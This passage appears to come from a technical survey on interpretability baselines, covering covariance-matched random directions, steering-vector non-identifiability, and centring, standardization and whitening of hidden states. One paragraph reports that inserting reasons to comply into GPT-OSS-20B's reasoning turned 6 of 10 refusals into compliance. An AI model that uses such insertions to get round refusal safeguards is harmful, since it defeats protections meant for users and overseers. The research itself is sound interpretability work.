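Covariance-matched directions are a poor replacement for uniform ones when one coordinate dominates the variance. Most of the random directions then lie close to that coordinate's axis, so they are nearly parallel or opposite to each other. If coordinate 1 of the toy model had a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10, about half of all pairs of covariance-matched directions would have a cosine above 0.95 or below −0.95.

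Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem while testing whether a model's direction for refusing requests overlaps with its directions for moral concepts. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two covariance-matched directions was 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B. Qwen's mean differences for two related sets of moral texts had a cosine of 0.90, which would be remarkable for uniform random directions but is below the 95th percentile for covariance-matched ones. That cosine is weak evidence of overlap, since the dominant coordinate alone could produce it. But hardly any cosine could count as strong evidence against this baseline, so it can't be used to distinguish real overlap from anisotropy.

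The remedy is to standardize the hidden states, leaving out attention-sink tokens, and recompute the concept directions and the null directions, which then spread out again. Reblitz-Richardson checked the procedure on OLMo-3, where no coordinate dominates, and the raw and standardized hidden states led to the same conclusion, as expected.

Standardization did not settle every case. The standardized score for the overlap between refusal and the moral concepts was 0.20, above the 0.10 for unrelated control directions. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the dominant dimensions instead, the score was 0.21, but the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55. Refusal therefore seems to share something with moral concepts under standardization but not under deletion. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the baseline can fix such a measurement, and recommends using a different token or prompt format.

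### Checking with a direction that should be there

A positive control shows whether a measurement can detect anything. For this control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral concept at a time and measured how much of its direction lay in the space spanned by the others. The moral concept directions should overlap clearly, so they should score higher than random directions.

At the last control token of the prompt in OLMo-3, the moral directions had projections of 0.40 to 0.47 onto the moral space, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for covariance-matched random directions. A low score for refusal at this token would therefore not be evidence for or against a link between refusal and morality, because even moral concepts score low there.

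Random directions score as high as the moral concepts at this token because its participation ratio is low, at 14.7. In an even cloud of k dimensions, a random direction has a projection of about √(3/k) onto a three-dimensional space, which is 0.45 for k = 14.7. Standardization lowered the random threshold only slightly, to 0.52.

A low participation ratio does not always ruin the measurement. Hidden states at the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B are at least as narrow, but the positive control there reached 0.53, against 0.48 for the random directions. Running the control is therefore safer than inferring its result from the participation ratio.

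Comparison with covariance-matched random directions also showed that a shift in GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states was not evidence about refusal in particular. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted increasingly strong reasons to comply into the model's reasoning, the hidden states moved steadily along the refusal direction towards compliance. But they moved as much along about one in five random directions, because the inserted text had changed them broadly. The model's replies did change, with 6 of 10 refusals turning into compliance.

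### Is there one direction for a concept?

Even a steering vector that beats every baseline may be one of many that work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with the matrix J, which describes how the output logits respond to small changes in the hidden state. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, then

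J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ then gives the same result as steering with v, so no one can tell from the model's outputs alone which of these vectors is the right one.

The argument requires a direction that changes no logit for any prompt, which may not exist exactly because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by showing that Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states from 200 prompts varied in only about 60 directions, although each state has 4,096 coordinates. But 200 hidden states can vary in at most 199 directions in any model, and a direction in which they vary little can still affect the output.

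They also tested steering directly by adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scoring the generated text with a classifier. The average difference in score was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, both negligible by convention.

The outputs were not the same, however. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits after adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. The logits moved 54–84% as much as they had under steering in Llama, and 85–105% as much in Qwen. The perpendicular vectors therefore affected the model in ways that the classifiers for the five traits did not detect.

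Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. The change from adding was 0.67–0.73 times the change from replacing in Qwen, and 0.47–0.68 times in Llama. Geometry explains most of this, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding the second to the first. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

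Other results fit the claim of equivalence less well. In tests of the vectors on different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise that large would also make real differences elsewhere hard to detect.

The main conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. If r is the gradient of a behaviour score, adding a small vector v changes the score by about r · v. Changing v by any vector perpendicular to r leaves r · v the same, so the vectors with the same effect form a space with only one dimension fewer than the full space. A random vector perpendicular to v is nearly perpendicular to r as well, which is why adding it hardly changes the score. But r can still be unique, so the fact that many steering vectors work doesn't show that the model lacks a particular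 direction for the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues measured r for sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and found a cosine of only 0.15 with their steering vector. They then built directions that had a cosine of 0.20 with r and were otherwise perpendicular to it. When side effects were matched, these directions raised the intended answer by 4.27 on average, slightly more than the steering vector's 4.23. A vector can therefore steer as well as the mean difference without closely resembling it.

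Their 960 null directions tell a similar story. The table groups them by their cosine with the steering vector.

| Average cosine with steering vector | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A cosine of 0.30 was enough for nearly three quarters of the effect. Matching by side effect helps to explain this, because if the rest of a direction neither changes the behaviour nor disturbs the neutral prompts, the experimenter can push further along it until the useful part is as large as before. The groups mix the three null families, so the table describes an association, and it covers one behaviour at one layer. Still, outperforming random directions shows only that a vector is one of the directions that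 steer the concept, and calling it *the* concept direction requires other evidence.

### Matching the baseline to the question

Vectors built for other purposes are often a harder test than random ones. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with four others of the same length. One was random, one came from another task, and two were differences between hidden states from prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled examples. They reported each effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's hidden states at every later layer.

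| Model | Steering vector | Random vector | Other three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.82 | at most 0.09 | at most 0.09 |

With only the random control, both vectors would have looked specific to their tasks. But in Qwen, the vector from a different task worked better than the intended one. The pushes were 77 times the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so Qwen may have responded to any strong push with a realistic structure. Each model had only one task, and the contrast between them may not hold for others.

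The right baseline depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

| Question | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the direction of the push matter? | Uniform directions with the same side effect, and the steering vector reversed | Many vectors computed from hidden states could pass |
| Is the result more than a tendency to follow dominant directions? | Covariance-matched directions, or random directions within the top components | Saturates when one direction dominates |
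| Do the labels matter? | Sign-randomized directions, reported with A | Many null directions resemble the steering vector |
| Is it this concept and not a related one? | Vectors for other concepts, and texts on which the two would have opposite effects | Covers only the alternatives that the researcher thought of |
| Could the measurement have detected the concept? | A direction known to be present | Requires a reliable example |

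Uniform directions and a reversed vector may be enough to support a claim that steering works. Claims about what the vector represents also require the comparison with other concepts, and a claim that something is absent requires the positive control.

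## What centring, standardization and whitening fix and what they damage

Researchers can also correct the hidden states themselves before computing a cosine, a probe or a steering vector. The table lists the main corrections for a hidden state h. Here μ is the mean, Σ the covariance matrix, s_j the standard deviation of coordinate j, and U a matrix whose columns are the top k principal components.

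| Correction | Formula | Removes | Leaves | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | h − μ | Common offset | All uneven variance | Directions of states close to the mean |
| Removing top components | (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ) | Offset and k dominant directions | Unevenness among the other components | Any concept along the deleted directions |
| Standardization | (h_j − μ_j) / s_j | Offset and outlier dimensions | Dominant directions shared by many coordinates | Low-variance coordinates, by amplifying their noise |
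| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ) | Offset and all uneven variance | Clusters and other structure that Σ does not describe | Low-variance directions, and large real differences between texts |
| Isotropy penalty | training loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*) | Uneven variance, if λ is positive | Common offset | The model under study |

Mu and Viswanath proposed removing the top components in 2018 to improve word vectors. Whitening has several versions because any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ satisfies the definition (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*). The versions differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same distances and cosines.

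The next table shows how well a mean difference works as a probe after each correction. The toy model uses the same concept as before. In the diagonal example, where all 100 coordinates rise and fall together, the concept adds 2 to coordinate 2. The mean and covariance come from texts without the concept.

| Correction | AUROC, toy model | AUROC, diagonal example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | 0.64 | 0.84 |
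| Standardization | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Top component removed | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whitening | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Centring does not change a difference of means because the offset cancels. It matters for cosines between hidden states, but a state close to the mean becomes a very short vector after centring, and a little noise can then turn it in any direction.

Standardization again does nothing in the diagonal example. Removing the top component succeeds in both cases, but only because most of the usable signal is in other components. That may not hold for every concept or model. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found in *Concepts Whisper* that six of eight models encoded English parts of speech mainly in the high-variance directions of their output embeddings. Qwen2.5 models showed the reverse. Deleting the top components could therefore remove grammatical information from one model but not from another.

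### Which texts supply the mean and covariance

In the earlier variant of the toy model where the concept shifts coordinate 1 by 40, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.999. The top component computed from texts without the concept is exactly coordinate 1, and removing it lowers the best possible AUROC to 0.92.

If we compute the components from an equal mix of texts with and without the concept, the concept adds variance and tilts the top component towards the mean difference. The tilt is only about 2 degrees, but removing this component cancels most of the concept's shift on coordinate 2 and lowers the best AUROC to 0.60. Neutral texts are therefore a safer source for the components, provided they vary in roughly the same way as the texts in the experiment.

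The way the covariance is computed can also matter little. Acharya and colleagues measured how far concept directions in 17 models lean towards the low-variance directions of the output embeddings. They computed the covariance in eight ways, varying the tokens, the centring and the weighting by word frequency. The average score ranged from −0.27 to −0.37, where a negative score means a lean towards low variance. Frequency weighting had the largest effect, but no choice changed the sign. But random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28, so the uneven variance itself accounts for much of the lean. Concept directions leaned further than random ones in 13 of the 17 models.

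### First tokens and template tokens

Centring can create an offset if the mean comes from the wrong tokens. For example, the earlier coordinate equals 10,000 at the first token of every 100-token text and 0 elsewhere, so its mean over all tokens is 100. Subtracting that mean puts every ordinary token at −100 on that coordinate. If the other 4,095 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean cosine between ordinary tokens rises from 0 to about 0.71.

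Standardization, by contrast, can shrink the coordinate's variation among ordinary tokens so much that a penalized probe would hardly use it. If that variation had a standard deviation of 1, for example, dividing by the coordinate's overall standard deviation of about 995 would reduce it to about 0.001.

Hämmerl and colleagues leave out special tokens when they average over a sentence. Chat templates need similar care because they add the same control tokens to every prompt, and a covariance matrix that includes those tokens partly describes the difference between template and content. If a probe reads only the last token, the mean and covariance should come from last tokens too.

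### How strongly to shrink the covariance

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so it multiplies the smallest components by the largest factors. These are also the components that a limited sample estimates worst. Suppose the true cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. For normally distributed data, the sample variances along the estimated components then range from about

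(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the sample has twice as many texts as coordinates, the variances measured along the sample's principal directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening new data with this sample would make its variance about 34 times larger in some directions than in others.

Shrinkage limits the damage by mixing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

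Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + α · τ · I

Here τ is the average variance per coordinate and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives full whitening, and α = 1 gives only centring and uniform rescaling. In the toy model, the largest variance is 100 times the others before whitening. After whitening, it is 16 times the others with α = 0.9, 2.9 times with α = 0.5 and 1.2 times with α = 0.1.

The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data by minimizing the expected error of the covariance estimate. But the result still depends on τ, which one dominant direction can inflate. In the birth-year experiment, the top component alone contributed 6.2 to τ, so even α = 0.1 would add more than 0.6 to every component's variance. A component with a variance of 0.01 would then keep less than 2% of the variance that full whitening gives it. Researchers who whiten should therefore report α and check whether their conclusion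 holds for other values.

### How whitening makes all points equally distant

If a sample has no more texts than the hidden states have coordinates, full whitening erases everything that distinguished one arrangement of those states from another. The states of n texts vary in at most n − 1 directions. We assume that they vary in all n − 1 and whiten only those directions.

Whitening gives each of these directions a variance of 1, which means that ZᵀZ has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to n. The table of dot products between texts, ZZᵀ, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Centring makes the rows of Z add up to zero, so the remaining eigenvalue of ZZᵀ is 0 and belongs to the vector of ones, written **1**. Only one matrix fits this description:

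ZZᵀ = nI − **11**ᵀ

Every whitened text therefore has squared length n − 1, and every pair has a dot product of −1. The squared distance between any two texts is

(n − 1) + (n − 1) + 2 = 2n

When whitening is fitted to only three texts, their hidden states always form an equilateral triangle, and with four texts they form a regular tetrahedron. The result would be the same if the hidden states were random numbers.

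Now give the texts any labels y_i of 0 or 1, and add up the whitened states of the texts labelled 1. The sum points along the mean difference, and it gives text j the score

n · (y_j − average label)

All texts labelled 1 get the same score and all the others share a lower one, so the AUROC is 1. Some direction could already separate the raw points, but after whitening even the plain mean difference separates them without training. Testing on new texts would reveal the failure, because this algebra does not determine their scores.

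Whitening also makes the cosine between two concepts uninformative about the model when the model has at least as many coordinates as there are texts. For two sets of labels on the same texts, the cosine between the whitened mean differences then equals the correlation between the labels. If half of 400 texts are French, and half of each language group is formal, the language and formality directions are exactly orthogonal in any model with at least 400 coordinates.

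With more texts than coordinates, the constraint weakens but does not disappear. If the whitened points have similar lengths, the typical size of the cosine between two of them is

√(1/d − 1/n)

This is 0 when n equals d and approaches 1/√d for very large samples. Whitening therefore determines the average size of the cosines, so only the pattern of which pairs have high or low cosines can carry information about the model.

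### The causal inner product

An influential proposal about the geometry of concepts relies on whitening. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every output embedding e with Ae and the final hidden state h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h leaves every logit e · h unchanged. The model's predictions therefore do not determine the angles between its output embeddings.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose the angles by a rule about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes all such concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and derive a family of possible inner products. They choose the simplest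 member:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(e)⁻¹ v

This inner product is the ordinary dot product after whitening the output embeddings. To preserve the logits, the hidden states need the opposite transformation, multiplication by Cov(e)^(1/2), which stretches them where the output embeddings vary most instead of whitening them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) uses this transformation to weight the pairs behind a steering vector, dividing each pair's difference by its length after the transformation. For final hidden states, that length is proportional to how much the difference changes the logits relative to one another.

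Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another, but this is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, whitening alone gives two token vectors a typical cosine of only about 0.015. The clearly larger values between related concepts, such as different verb forms, are more informative because whitening does not produce them by default.

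Their steering experiment looks like independent support, but it is closely tied to the same numbers. They added c · Cov(e)⁻¹u to the final hidden state, where u is the direction for a concept such as gender. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the balance between "King" and "king". Because logits are linear in the final hidden state, the change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is exactly

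c · (e_King − e_king)ᵀ Cov(e)⁻¹ u

The side effect on capitalization is c times the causal inner product between capitalization and gender, so if whitening makes that product small, the side effect must also be small. The method may still be useful for steering the last layer, but its success is only weak evidence about whether training organized the concepts this way.

A comparison with random words gives stronger evidence that the concepts have directions. For every concept except the one linking things to their parts (26 of 27), the difference between the words in each pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Whitening does not by itself make these differences align, so it does not explain the result.

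Acharya and colleagues tested whether the particular directions in Cov(e) matter. They carried concept vectors from one language to another by whitening both spaces, rotating one onto the other and undoing the whitening. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of Cov(e) but used random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the control did so in 51.0%. They conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, but both win rates are so close to 50% that there was hardly any benefit to explain. They also added 0.1 to every variance, which would nearly cancel the whitening if the embeddings' own variances were much smaller than 0.1.

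### What random concepts showed

Park and two of the same colleagues, joined by Yibo Jiang, later applied the inner product to hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give each category a vector ℓ and predict, for example, that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Moving towards "animal" should then leave the balance between mammals and birds unchanged. They also predict that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. They report both patterns in Gemma-2B, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

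The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the analysis with the original code on categories that should not show this geometry. One test used five "nonsense" categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found the same orthogonality and the same kind of simplex. Joy was also orthogonal to sadness, although the two are opposites. Animal categories still showed the same geometry when the critics replaced Gemma's output embeddings with random, untrained ones.

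The result for emotions is open to dispute. Some contexts make both joyful and sad words more likely, so a cosine of 0 between them is defensible. The results for nonsense categories and untrained embeddings are harder to dispute.

The equal-distance formula shows why they behave like real categories. In the extreme case with no more tokens than coordinates, let each category's vector be the average of its whitened tokens. If a parent category has m of the n tokens, its vector has squared length n/m − 1. Its dot product with the vector of any smaller category inside it is also n/m − 1, so the difference is exactly 0, whatever the tokens mean. The critique's version of this argument uses six letters and invented categories such as "blegg", but it sums the token vectors, while the identity requires their average.

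Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has coordinates, so the identity holds only approximately. The critique's estimate of the error is about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which examined 28 bilingual contrasts in three models and found the contrasts largely separable under this inner product.

### Which shuffles test the hierarchy

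In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the parent–child test on Gemma-2B, using randomly assigned parents as a control. The cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent was close to 0 for true parents but far from 0 for random ones.

Comparing against random parents does not fully answer the critique, because random parents both break the link in meaning and put the child's tokens outside the parent's set. The second change alone is enough to shift the cosine. If the token vectors are all equally distant from one another, the child set is a quarter of the parent's size and the vocabulary is large, the cosine is 0 for a true parent and about −0.45 for an unrelated one. A better control keeps every child inside its parent and shuffles which vector belongs to which word.

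The hierarchy held up in another test by Nava and Wyart that used shuffles of this kind. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and predicted that the main directions of variation among the word vectors would separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and finer ones later. Gemma's output embeddings matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did, even when the shuffle only moved vectors within the same tree. The match also appeared without whitening, so whitening did not create it. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where most probing takes place.

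They also offer a simple explanation for the geometry. Words that are close in the hierarchy co-occur more often in text, and vectors built only from an idealized version of these co-occurrence rates show nearly the same parent–child orthogonality. The hierarchy in the embeddings is real, but the model need not have developed a special mechanism for it.

### Similarity tasks

The strongest case for whitening comes from models that were not trained to produce meaningful cosine similarities. In 2021, Jianlin Su et al. and Junjie Huang et al. applied whitening to BERT's sentence vectors, and Acharya et al. cite both studies as evidence that whitening helps. Hämmerl et al. extended the test to multiple languages. They averaged each sentence's hidden states and used cosine similarity to find its translation among about 1,000 candidates, for 36 languages paired with English. They also compared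 cosine similarities with human similarity ratings.

The table compares XLM-R and mBERT, two general multilingual models, with S-BERT, a version of XLM-R trained on translations to produce good sentence vectors. The last column shows the average across four sets of sentence pairs.

| Model | Correction | Correct translations | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | None | 50.4% | 0.06 |
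| XLM-R | 18 large coordinates set to zero | 60.1% | not measured |
| XLM-R | Top components removed within clusters | 69.0% | 0.31 |
| XLM-R | Whitening | 70.0% | 0.33 |
| mBERT | None | 37.5% | 0.19 |
| mBERT | Whitening | 45.1% | 0.23 |
| S-BERT | None | 85.2% | 0.64 |
| S-BERT | Top components removed within clusters | 86.4% | 0.61 |
| S-BERT | Whitening | 87.4% | 0.62 |

Whitening greatly improved XLM-R, and removing 12 components from each cluster of sentences did nearly as well. But low anisotropy was clearly not enough for good retrieval. Whitened XLM-R, with a mean cosine of almost exactly 0, found far fewer translations than uncorrected S-BERT, which had a mean cosine of 0.35. Whitening S-BERT slightly improved its retrieval and slightly worsened its agreement with the ratings.

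These results also depend on how the researchers fitted the correction. Hämmerl and colleagues computed it from the test sentences, which is impractical for a system that receives one query at a time. Each rating test had 250 sentence pairs, so it had at most 500 sentences, fewer than the 768 coordinates. Fully whitening all of a test's sentences together would therefore have made every cosine the same, leaving no correlation with the ratings.

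### Clusters and classification

A short calculation shows how whitening can hurt when a few large differences carry the meaning. Suppose half of the texts have a concept. Let D² = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ be the squared distance between the two classes, measured relative to the variation within them. After whitening with the covariance of all the texts, the squared distance between the class means is

D² / (1 + D²/4)

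This never exceeds 4, however far apart the classes were before whitening. In a space with 768 dimensions, the average squared distance between two whitened texts is 1,536. The average is at most 1,538 for texts from different classes and at least 1,534 for texts from the same class. With normally distributed noise, individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, so a clustering method that compares distances would have little chance of finding even two perfectly separated classes.

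A linear probe without a penalty would still separate them, since whitening does not change its predictions. The loss affects methods that treat all directions as equally important. This agrees with a 2024 result by Mickus and colleagues, which, according to Bernas and colleagues, shows that fully isotropic spaces are not always compatible with clusters and linear classification. The loss may also explain why whitening did little for S-BERT, whose training had already enlarged the differences that matter for similarity.

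Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. Hämmerl and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues (2022) trained several BERT-like models with penalties that make hidden states more isotropic, but scores on standard language-understanding tasks did not consistently improve. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models had little to gain because their hidden states were already isotropic within local regions. Rudman and Eickhoff's models tended to do better when the penalty made their variance less even.

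Such penalties are also unsuitable for correcting a measurement, because they change the model's weights. A probe or steering vector fitted afterwards describes a different model from the one the researcher meant to study. Centring or whitening a stored copy of the hidden states avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Whitening before training sparse autoencoders

A more recent use of whitening is in training sparse autoencoders. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained them on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitened inputs. They fitted the whitening on 20,480 hidden states for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, many more than the 768 and 2,304 coordinates in each model's hidden states, and undid it before measuring the reconstruction error.

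They tested ReLU autoencoders, which incur a penalty for every active feature, and Top-K autoencoders, which always keep a fixed number of features. Higher values are better in every row.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing with a single feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
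| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one class without others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Single-feature probing improved by about 0.055 in both designs. This is the most convincing gain, and it suggests that whitening helps an autoencoder give individual concepts their own features.

The 372% improvement for ReLU autoencoders in the last row is relative to a starting value close to zero, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still scored below the ordinary Top-K ones. Part of the ReLU gain may also come from a change in sparsity, because rescaling the inputs changes how strongly the same penalty acts and so can change the number of active features. Top-K autoencoders fix this number, which rules out that explanation, and whitening did not significantly improve either of their last two scores.

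Whitening more than doubled the shortfall in preserved prediction for ReLU autoencoders, from 2.0% to 4.6%, and roughly tripled it for Top-K, from 1.0% to 3.2%, though both stayed below 5%. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may lead the autoencoder to use some of its capacity on noisy directions. Whitening therefore looks worthwhile for finding features that detect concepts, but less so when researchers put the reconstruction back into the model to study the model's behaviour.
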